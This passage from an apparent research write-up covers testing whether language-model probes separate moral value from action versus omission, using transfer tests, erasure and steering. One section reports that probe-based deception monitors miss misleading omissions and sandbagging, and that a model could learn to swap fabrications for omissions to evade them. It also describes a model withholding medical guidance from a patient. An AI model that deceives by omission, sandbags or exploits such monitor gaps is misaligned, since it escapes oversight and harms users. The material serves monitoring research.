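This is nearly as long as the true interaction of 0.5 in the first example, and almost all of it is perpendicular to u. A team could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model represents harmful actions differently, when it only gives them more weight.

A simple remedy is to split the situations into two halves, compute I in each, and take the dot product of the two results. If the noise in the two halves is unrelated, the product on average equals the true squared length of the interaction. That would be 0.25 in the first example and 0 if there were no interaction, give or take about 0.01.

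A real interaction along another line still has more than one explanation. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when one brain region responds more to task A and another responds more to task B, a pattern called a double dissociation. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, explain how one process could produce this pattern, even though it seems to show two. The first region might respond most to light demands and the second to heavy ones, and task B might be more demanding.

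Likewise, a model might represent mild wrongdoing along one direction and atrocities along another, and the harmful actions in a set might be worse than the harmful omissions. Chatham and Badre propose a fuller factorial design, which here means writing mild and severe versions of both the actions and the omissions. Suppose one direction then responds only to severity and another only to action. A single underlying quantity could explain these results only if one of the responses reversed twice as that quantity grew, which is hard to believe.

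### Transfer tests in both directions

A transfer test shows how these differences affect a probe's performance. The team trains one probe on actions and tests it on omissions, then trains another on omissions and tests it on actions. The table shows what a difference-of-means probe would score in the two examples if the activations also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

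| Example | Trained on | AUC on actions | AUC on omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action weighs more (−2u) | Actions | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Harm by action weighs more (−2u) | Omissions | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Harm by action has an extra component (−u + 3w) | Actions | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Harm by action has an extra component (−u + 3w) | Omissions | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When the model only gives harmful actions more weight than harmful omissions, a probe trained on actions and a probe trained on omissions have the same direction and rank the texts identically. When the representations of harmful actions also contain an extra component, the probe trained on actions relies on it and loses much of its accuracy on omissions, while the probe trained on omissions works equally well on both. Testing transfer only from actions to omissions, or only from omissions to actions, would miss this asymmetry.

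AUC does not depend on the threshold, which can be wrong even when the probe's direction is right. In the first example, the probe trained on actions flags 93% of bad actions at its midpoint threshold but only 69% of bad omissions. The probe trained on omissions flags 98% of bad actions, but also 16% of good ones. The team should report accuracy at a fixed threshold for each of the four kinds of text, alongside the AUCs.

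An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the new texts in reverse, which is easy to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers truth probes trained on texts where the true answer is always the one the prompt prescribes, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same fitted probe. On texts where the two labels are opposites, their AUCs add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, whether or not the model still represents the truth. For one prompt variant, two probes that were perfect on held-out texts of the original kind scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conflicting texts.

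A moral probe would have the same problem if every bad text in its contrast set described an action and every good text described an omission. It would then fail on good actions and bad omissions because of the contrast set, not because the model lacks a representation of moral value.

### Splits, baselines and resampling

All versions of a situation and its twin should go together in either the training set or the test set. If the alarm texts were in the training set and the heater texts in the test set, a probe could learn to associate "off" with bad and then fail on the heater texts for a reason unrelated to omissions.

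The choice of layer needs the same care, because the best of thirty layers will look good partly by luck. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measures how much luck contributes. On 45 pairs of true and false statements, the truth direction reached an AUC of 0.938 at the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, 200 times with the true and false labels randomly swapped within pairs. The average AUC was still 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. To test an interaction this way, the team would instead randomly swap D_act and D_om within each situation.

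The same paper suggests an easy check, which is to test the probe on activations from before the first layer. If every text ends with the same full stop, these activations are identical at that token, so the probe's AUC should be exactly 0.5. When the statements ended with the answer word instead, the AUC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models. A moral probe that beats chance at this point is detecting the last word or has a bug.

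A word-counting classifier should go through the same splits and transfer tests as the probe, in addition to the cue-only baseline. If it also transfers from actions to omissions, some word still correlates with the label, and the probe's success is little evidence that it detects moral evaluation.

Bootstrapping estimates how much the direction depends on which situations the team wrote. From 100 pairs of twin situations, the team draws 100 pairs at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes G and I, and repeats the whole process a thousand times. In the first example, the interaction I is 0.2 times as long as G. If 95% of the resampled ratios fall between 0.1 and 0.3, the extra weight on actions is unlikely to be an accident of which situations the team wrote. A range from −0.1 to 0.5 would leave that possibility open. The team draws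 twin pairs because texts about the same alarm share incidental features, so drawing individual texts would make the range misleading.

### The precedent of truth and negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) applied this analysis to truth probes in *Truth Is Universal*, with truth in place of moral value and negation in place of omission. They investigated why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and found that two directions were needed to represent truth, a general one and one that reverses when a statement contains "not".

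*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* computes the two directions as G and I are computed above, from the sum and difference of the truth directions for plain and negated statements. The direction from plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

A short identity explains the reversal. Because D_act = G + I and D_om = G − I, their dot product is

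D_act · D_om = |G|² − |I|²

A difference-of-means probe trained on one kind of text reverses on the other when the interaction is longer than the general direction. In the truth study, the directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. Assuming both had length 1, the general direction had length 0.54 and the interaction 0.84.

The relative size of the two parts depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that reverses with "not" dominates at layer 7, but Poulis and colleagues found that each direction accounted for about 33% of the truth-related variance at layer 12, and the general one accounted for more by layer 16. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a snapshot of a transition. A moral probe could go through a similar transition, and measuring the lengths of G and I at every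 layer would reveal it.

The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Leaving out "Answer:" largely restored the match. A moral direction fitted at the full stop of a bare statement may therefore not work at the position where a chatbot is about to answer.

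Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested transfer from plain to negated statements on six topics, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. Probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-70B. Because a score of 0.51 would pass, success means only that the ranking did not reverse, and the probe may still be of little use. As a control, the paper tested Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and the AUCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

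Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used a method that looks for several contrasting properties at once. On statements about cities in Llama-2-7B, it found one direction for truth, one for whether the statement contains "not", and one for whether the named city really is in the named country. (The method always returns perpendicular directions, so the right angles between them are not a finding.)

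For the city-and-country direction, an interaction between truth and negation is just a signal for whether the city and country match, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. The alarm's starting position has the same role in the nurse texts, which is why they need the heater twin.

Schouten and Bloem's method can also expose a cue that nobody annotated. On a set of questions about the likelier cause or effect of an event, the direction of strongest contrast between right and wrong answers classified them at close to chance. The researchers looked at the texts with the most extreme scores and found that this direction separated pleasant from unpleasant events. The second-strongest direction identified the right answers with 70% accuracy. Affective valence will probably turn up in the same way when the method is used on moral texts.

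### Shi's rule and consequence study

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, applied a crossed design to moral judgment. The first factor is whether a question asks if an action is acceptable given a stated rule or given its effects on the people involved. The second is whether the correct answer is permissive or prohibitive. The scenarios come from ETHICS and two similar collections. The training set has 720 texts, 180 for each combination of the two factors, with another 240 for choosing a layer and 240 for testing.

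Shi trained logistic probes for framing and for judgment on the last-token activations of three models, then correlated the probes' scores for the texts with the labels and with each other.

| Model | Layer | Framing score and framing | Framing score and judgment | Judgment score and judgment | Framing score and judgment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
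| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Each probe's output follows its own label closely and barely changes with the other label. Shi concludes that the models represent framing and judgment along two separate directions rather than on a single scale of strictness.

Shi also steered Qwen along the framing direction, with a step about 14% as long as a typical activation, and measured how far its answers moved between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The shifts were large, and in a comparison at a lower strength they were more than twice those from random directions. On ten pairs of questions, each with a rule question and a consequence question that had opposite answers, steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four to seven. It changed none of the answers to the consequence questions,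 eight of which were already correct. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so Shi does not argue that the models need them.

Two of the paper's tables give conflicting steering results for the same model, layer and strength. One shows permissive rule questions moving 2.0 points towards "acceptable", and the other shows them moving 1.1 points away from it. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its size may be real.

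The harder test used 32 new handwritten questions, half moral and half legal. The table shows how often four classifiers identified the framing.

| Classifier | Original style of question | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Handwritten keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Single-word counts | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts including word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |

The probe answered 19 of 32 questions correctly (0.594). Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time, so the test provides little evidence that the probe generalizes. Shi reports that a list of keywords did better, and claims only that the probe goes beyond the word statistics of its training questions, though even that is uncertain with 32 questions.

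Another of Shi's tests supports the same conclusion. Shi trained probes on three of the four groups of scenarios and tested them on the group left out. Probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on three of the groups, but only 0.517 on the fourth, where both framings open with the same words. Shi notes that the direction learned without this fourth group still had a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the direction learned from all four, but the two would have been similar anyway because most of their training texts were the same.

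The judgment probe's perfect score on the original questions is also suspicious, because Qwen itself answered them correctly only 61% of the time. Qwen may represent judgments that it fails to express, or the permissive and prohibitive questions may have differed in some way that was easier to detect than their moral content.

### Why a near-zero correlation is easy to get

Shi's low correlations are weak evidence that the two representations are separate, because a balanced set makes low correlations likely whether or not they are. Half of the rule questions and half of the consequence questions have permissive answers, so knowing the judgment doesn't help to predict the framing. Including judgment in the framing score therefore doesn't help logistic regression predict the framing, and removing it as noise may help.

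That removal can hide an overlap. Suppose framing moves activations along (1, 0) and judgment moves them along (0.5, 0.87), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The score of a probe with weights (0.87, −0.5) changes with framing but has zero correlation with judgment. Finding the overlap requires comparing the differences of means, which follow the directions in which the activations move.

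Shi also calculated the correlations on the training texts. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions and there were only 720 texts, so a linear classifier can usually fit any labels. If Shi had given the texts two balanced sets of random labels, each classifier's scores would probably have correlated strongly with its own labels and hardly at all with the other set. The scores on held-out texts show that framing and judgment are both detectable, but not that the model represents them separately.

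A correlation also averages over the whole set. If permissive answers raised the framing score by one point among rule questions and lowered it by one point among consequence questions, the overall correlation would be zero, but the four averages would show a strong interaction.

Finally, Shi's texts are balanced overall but not within each source, so a probe can partly predict a scenario's framing from its source. Shi acknowledges this and recommends crossing the factors within each source. Twin situations written to the same plan do this for action and omission.

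Shi also argues that the two directions are separate because the order in which they were added to the activations mattered relatively little. But the order effect fell at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs of directions, so about one random pair in twelve had an effect at least as small. This is weaker evidence than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests.

### What monitors miss when the harm is an omission

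Companies can use probes as monitors that flag harmful or deceptive behaviour while a model runs. Even a probe with exactly the right direction can miss bad omissions. In the example where harmful actions weigh more, a monitor with its threshold set to flag only 1% of good conduct will catch 75% of bad actions but 37% of bad omissions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a harm probe on matched actions and omissions. The nearest evidence comes from work on deception, because a model can mislead by leaving something out. Some deception detectors exclude such cases by design. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) detect falsehoods well, with a median AUC of 0.94 on one set of lies, but they aren't meant to detect true statements that mislead.

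In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) expected fabrications to be easier to detect than omissions. They trained separate probes on lies of fabrication, exaggeration and omission, then tested each on four other kinds of deception. At the deeper of two layers, training on omissions worked best on both tests that put the model in a harmful context, while training on fabrications worked best when the model lied about what it was. The test sets did not isolate omissions, so the study shows what a probe learns from omissions but not how well other probes detect them.

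One of its results does come close to a transfer test. In one test set, a model withholds information by falsely denying that it knows how to do something hazardous. Logistic probes trained on fabrications had AUCs of 0.14 and 0.13 on this set in Mistral-Small-24B, so they usually scored the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on the same kind of denial, and applied after a follow-up question about deception, reached about 0.95. The information was available, but the fabrication probes either used it in the wrong direction or responded to something else, such as the tone of a refusal.

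Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, also resembles an omission. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a general deception probe on sandbagging in Gemma-2-9B and got an AUC of 0.518, barely better than guessing. They built their probes by telling the model to be honest or dishonest before it made factual statements. With an instruction about concealment, the AUC rose to 0.657. They chose that instruction because it did best on the same test set, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

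In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie-detecting probe to help train language models. The probe wrongly flagged many more honest answers as lies when they applied it to a different dataset from the one they had trained it on.

Their main experiment shows how a probe that misses omissions could teach a model to replace fabrications with misleading omissions. The detector decides which answers go to a careful labeler, and the labels then train the model. Labelers prefer a lie to the honest answer 12% of the time if the detector flags it and 73% of the time if the detector misses it. If a detector flagged 99% of fabrications but only 10% of misleading omissions, labelers would prefer the fabrication to the truth about 13% of the time and the omission about 67% of the time.

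Better probes won't help if the labels also miss harm caused by omission. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had language models grade medical advice for harm caused by what it said and by what it left out. In one case, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested ways to get a prescription, but withheld the dose-reduction schedule that it gave to a doctor asking about the same problem.

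A detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses, and a simpler AI judge gave 477 of them a score of zero for omission harm. Two physicians who applied the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras traces the problem to the rubric, which gives a low omission score to any refusal that directs the user to usable help. A probe trained on those scores would learn to classify most of these omissions as harmless.

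## Testing by intervention whether the two signals are separate

A moral probe may rank good and bad texts correctly among both actions and omissions even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs and see which answers change. The same method can test whether moral value and action are separate signals. If they are, changing one signal should not change the model's answers about the other.

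### Information that a model has but does not use

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover how deeply brackets were nested from tiny models that process strings of brackets, but removing the directions those probes used had almost no effect on the models' performance. The models depended on the identity of the last bracket still open, and performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the one attention link that carried it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar gap in human brains. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object.

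You can't tell from a probe's weights which case applies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many simpler features, to take apart a truth probe. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights seldom changed the model's answers. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many.

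### Steering, ablation and reversal

Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction to the activation. Ablation and reversal are the removal and the sign flip that Cho and colleagues applied to their moral direction. For an activation h and a direction d of length 1, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give these formulas:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (d·h)d

reversal: h′ = h − 2(d·h)d

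Ablation and reversal both measure from zero, which can make their results misleading. Suppose good texts score 9 along d and bad texts score 11. Ablation moves both to 0, and reversal moves them to −9 and −11. The model never normally produces such values, so its answers might change only because the edit disrupted it. Subtracting the average activation μ first avoids this. The formula h′ = h − (d·(h − μ))d moves every text to the average, 10, and doubling the subtracted term swaps 9 and 11.

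Steering tests whether changing the direction is enough to change an answer, while ablation tests whether the answer depends on that direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined two features linked to whether Gemma answers a question or admits that it doesn't know. Which feature appeared more important depended on whether its value was inserted or removed. Inserting the first feature's value produced 12% of the normal difference in behavior, and removing it eliminated 7%. For the second feature, the figures were 5% and 20%.

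### Erasing a property

Ablating a probe's weight direction disables that probe, but a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), therefore fits a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers do no better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether removing grammatical properties from a language model hurt its word predictions, and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property.

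Each round of iterative projection removes another direction, which may carry unrelated information. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions hurt the model's main task more than iterative projection did. Any damage from iterative projection in those cases is therefore poor evidence that the model needed the property being removed.

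*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W whitens the activations, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no label such as action or omission, that part lies along a single direction. After the edit, actions and omissions have the same average activation. This guarantees that, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that always makes the same prediction. Among all linear edits with this guarantee, LEACE changes the activations least.

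Ablating the difference-of-means direction also makes the two averages equal, so it has the same guarantee, though it may change the activations more. Ablating the direction given by a logistic probe's weights generally does not make the averages equal, so it lacks this guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the texts used to fit the eraser. A new linear probe must fail on those texts, so its failure isn't evidence of anything. On new texts, the error grows with the ratio of dimensions to texts. With 800 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a team should use plain ablation or reduce the dimensions first, then check the result on held-out situations.

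### What erasure does to moral value

The original worked example shows what goes wrong when moral value and action are correlated in the fitting texts. Actions made up 90% of the bad texts and 30% of the good ones, so 75% of the actions were bad, compared with 12.5% of the omissions. The average action minus the average omission is therefore 4v − 1.25u, which includes moral value as well as action. An eraser for action has to remove this whole direction, which in two dimensions leaves only one score, the u part plus 0.3125 times the v part.

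| Kind of text | Moral value before erasure | Score left after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | −1 | 0.25 |
| Bad omission | −1 | −1 |
| Good action | 1 | 2.25 |
| Good omission | 1 | 1 |

Actions and omissions now both average 0.75, as guaranteed. But every action scores 1.25 points above the omission of the same moral value, so action is still detectable within each group and now makes conduct look better. The gap between the good and bad averages has also shrunk from 2 to 1.25. If the team instead fits the eraser on a crossed set, the difference is 4v, and erasure leaves moral value intact.

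This conflict arises whenever two properties are correlated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that no edit can then make one property linearly undetectable, both overall and within each level of the other, and still keep a linear signal for the other. They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE erased the overall linear signal for the tube, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the property to be kept, but He and colleagues show that it faces the same conflict.

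They fix this by removing the difference within each group. For moral texts, this means removing the difference between actions and omissions among the bad texts and again among the good ones. In the example, both differences are 4v, so the method works even on the uneven set.

But it can fail badly for a wrongness probe. Suppose harmful actions carry twice the wrongness of harmful omissions, with representations −2u + 4v and −u. The difference between action and omission is then 4v − u among the bad texts and 4v among the good ones. Removing both directions also removes u, which leaves no moral signal. If wrongness itself depends on action, an eraser can't remove everything that depends on action and keep wrongness intact.

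### Five factors behind blame

The closest published precedent for a test of moral value and action is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026). They wrote 7,639 questions in English and Chinese about how responsible or blameworthy somebody is, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Of these, 4,776 use constructed scenarios and 2,863 use rewritten conflicts from Reddit. In one scenario, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that one has workers inside. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. Two psychology experts separately judged every question, and the benchmark keeps only the questions on which they agreed.

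The researchers probed for five factors:

- intention: the person performed the action deliberately, whether or not they wanted its result
- voluntariness: nobody forced or ordered them to do it
- foreknowledge: they knew what could happen, or should have known
- controllability: they had the means to prevent it
- obligation: they had a duty to prevent it

The researchers fitted logistic probes in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the activation just before the model output its judgment. The constructed scenarios came in eight types, such as traffic accidents and military strikes. For these, they trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing a setting.

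Most probes in the middle and later layers beat chance. Probes for intention and obligation came close to 90% balanced accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, while foreknowledge was harder to detect. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. In most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier based on letter sequences in the text. They did so less consistently in the two smaller models, where wording may explain more of the result.

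To turn the probes into separate steering directions, Yu and colleagues removed from each probe's weights w whatever the other four probes' weights could account for. If the columns of M are those four sets of weights, the new direction is

v = w − M(MᵀM + γI)⁻¹Mᵀw

scaled to length 1, where γ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Moving along the intention direction then leaves the other four probes' scores almost unchanged.

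The researchers added or subtracted eight units of each factor's direction just before the model answered, expecting addition to raise the judgment and subtraction to lower it. A question counted as a success only if every possible push moved the answer the expected way, so a "medium" answer had to rise with one push and fall with the other. A factor passed at a layer if significantly more than half of the questions succeeded in each of three comparisons: with the unedited answer, with a random direction and with a direction from a shuffled-label probe.

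Each layer had 50 tests, one for each combination of five models, two kinds of judgment and five factors. At 60% of the way through the layers, 33 tests passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in every model for both judgments at 60% and 80% depth, accounting for 20 of the 33 passes at 60%. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability had the fewest passes.

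These tests are strict, and random disturbance can't explain the passing results. But the probes read the activation just before the answer, so an intention probe could partly detect the upcoming word "high" rather than how the model represents the person. A shuffled-label direction would not share this flaw, so comparing against one can't rule it out. Removing what the five probes have in common helps, but may not remove all of the signal from the upcoming answer.

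Intention and obligation also passed in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five models, even though its rankings of who deserved more blame were almost unrelated to the experts' (an average correlation of 0.009). This is a reason to worry, because a model that hardly tracks blame is unlikely to have a sound calculation of blame for the directions to influence.

The results from earlier in the text are more reassuring. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, probes averaged 73.8% across models, factors and layers, compared with 71.1% just before the answer. Edits at the end of the prompt also changed some later judgments, mostly in the Llama models. However, the p-values were calculated as if questions about the same scenario were independent, which overstates the evidence. None of the five factors distinguishes action from omission, so that distinction still needs to be tested.

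### Three questions about the same text

A direct way to tell whether a direction changes the model's view of the person or only its verdict is to ask about both. For the nurse and the alarm, the questions could be "Did the nurse change the alarm's setting?", "Was the outcome bad?" and "Was the nurse's conduct wrong?" The team steers the same text along the moral direction and then along the action direction, and records how all three answers move:

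1. Fit both directions on half of the situations in a crossed set. The moral direction is G, as before. The action direction is the average difference between actions and omissions, taken separately among good and bad texts.
2. Choose the layer and strength on a quarter of the situations and keep the last quarter for the test.
3. Add the direction throughout the scenario and put the question after it, so that the same edited scenario precedes all three questions.
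4. Record the log-odds of "yes" over "no" as well as the answer. A confident model can shift a long way without changing its answer.
5. Ask each question in a reversed form too, such as "Did the nurse leave the setting as it was?"
6. Repeat everything with 100 random directions and with shuffled-label directions of the same length.

The reversed questions show whether a direction just makes the model more likely to answer "yes", much as Xu and colleagues' steering changed which letter the models preferred. Half the difference between the two shifts in log-odds measures the change in the model's assessment of what the nurse did, and the average of the two shifts measures the added bias towards "yes".

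The table gives the predictions for a wrongness probe under three hypotheses.

| Steer towards | Question | The signals are separate | The moral probe is an action detector | Action contributes to wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Did the person act? | No change | More "yes" | No change |
| Bad | Was the outcome bad? | No change | No change | No change |
| Bad | Was the act wrong? | More "yes" | Same as when steering towards action | More "yes" |
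| Action | Did the person act? | More "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Action | Was the outcome bad? | No change | No change | No change |
| Action | Was the act wrong? (harmful texts) | No change | More "yes" only if the model itself treats action as worse | More "yes" |
| Action | Was the act wrong? (harmless texts) | No change | As for harmful texts, if the model condemns all action | No change |

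For an outcome probe, the second row should instead be "more yes" in the first and third columns. The last two rows have to stay separate because averaging over harmful and harmless texts would halve the effect in the third column. The last two hypotheses can also both be true, because a probe may detect only action even when the model, correctly or not, treats action as adding to wrongness.

Steering towards "bad", as in the first row, could raise the action answers even if the two directions are perpendicular, because people see more agency in conduct they condemn and a model might show the same pattern. The team can check this with an action probe at the steered layer. The edit changes the probe's score by α times the dot product of the probe's weights and the moral direction. If the score changes at that layer, the directions overlap, which is how steering spilled over between word-meaning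 axes. If it changes only in later layers, those layers probably derive the action from the wrongness.

Another test is to remove the part that the moral and action directions share, as Yu and colleagues did. The mixed probe from the first worked example had the direction −2u + 2.4v. Removing its overlap with a clean action direction, v, leaves −2u, which is purely moral. If steering along the remaining direction no longer affects the wrongness answers, the original effect came from action. The action direction has to come from balanced texts, because using the uneven direction 4v − 1.25u instead would leave about −1.1u − 0.4v, and steering along that would push texts towards omission as well as badness.

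Finally, the team can erase the action signal with an eraser fitted on the crossed set and ask the questions again. If the signals are separate, the model's answers about who acted should become unreliable, but its wrongness judgments should not change. If the action signal contributes to those judgments, the model should no longer rate harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, but it should still rate both as worse than harmless conduct.

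### When nothing changes

Most of the predictions in the "separate" column are that nothing changes, but an intervention that is too weak would also change nothing. Unchanged action answers under moral steering are therefore evidence of separation only if steering along the action direction with the same strength does change them. Suppose action steering shifts the log-odds of the action answers by 3.0, and moral steering shifts them by 0.1, with a margin of error of 0.2. The effect of moral steering on these answers is then at most about a tenth of the effect of action steering, which is much more informative than "not significant".

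The first check is whether the edit changed the representation it was meant to change. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tests this with validation probes trained on separate texts where the two properties are uncorrelated. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed the other one. In BERT's last layer, iterative nullspace projection had a completeness of only 0.33. A method that used the same classifiers to push activations to the opposite side of their decision boundaries had a completeness of 1.00, with only slightly lower selectivity (0.72 against 0.78).

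Canby and colleagues suggest that removal works less well than reversal because it creates activations that match no possible sentence. They studied singular and plural subjects, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither. It is similarly hard to imagine a nurse who neither changed the alarm nor left it alone. This may be why removing the moral direction in *Value Entanglement* had no effect while reversing it changed the ratings. A team that finds no effect from removal should try reversal before drawing a conclusion.

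A complete edit can also have no effect because the model keeps the information elsewhere. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language. To look for such copies, the team can fit new probes to later layers and other token positions after the edit. If the probes still detect the property, the team can apply LEACE at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing.

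Patching, which Raimondi and colleagues used to study the Knobe effect, helps the team find the right layer and position. The team copies the activation at the final full stop of the action text into the run on the omission text. If the model's answer about action changes, the model uses information at that point, and a direction that had no effect there was either too weak or the wrong one. If the answer doesn't change, the team can patch more positions or other layers. The best layers for language steering differed between models and even between pairs of languages, so a layer that worked in one model is only a starting point for another.

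Steering needs to be tested at a range of strengths, expressed as a share of the typical activation's length, because a push of eight units may be large in one model and small in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a truth direction that had no consistent effect at up to 8.6% of that length. In that test, the model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, so steering could only have raised it. The study also matched the sign of each push to the correct answer, in case a fixed push helped on some questions and hurt on others. For moral texts, reporting the four combinations of value and action separately guards against opposite effects cancelling out in the same way. Very strong pushes also need a check that the model still understands the text, such as an unrelated question about it.

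The activations may also encode the difference between actions and omissions nonlinearly. For example, one part of the activation could be +1 for good actions and bad omissions, and −1 for bad actions and good omissions. Its average would be the same for actions and omissions, and for good and bad texts, so LEACE would not remove it. But a classifier given the moral label could use this number to tell actions from omissions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover a property after linear erasure, so the team should train a small neural network on the erased activations, with the moral label as an extra input. If the network identifies actions in new situations, linear erasure was not enough. In BERT, Canby and colleagues found nonlinear edits more reliable in the first nine layers and linear edits more reliable in the last three.
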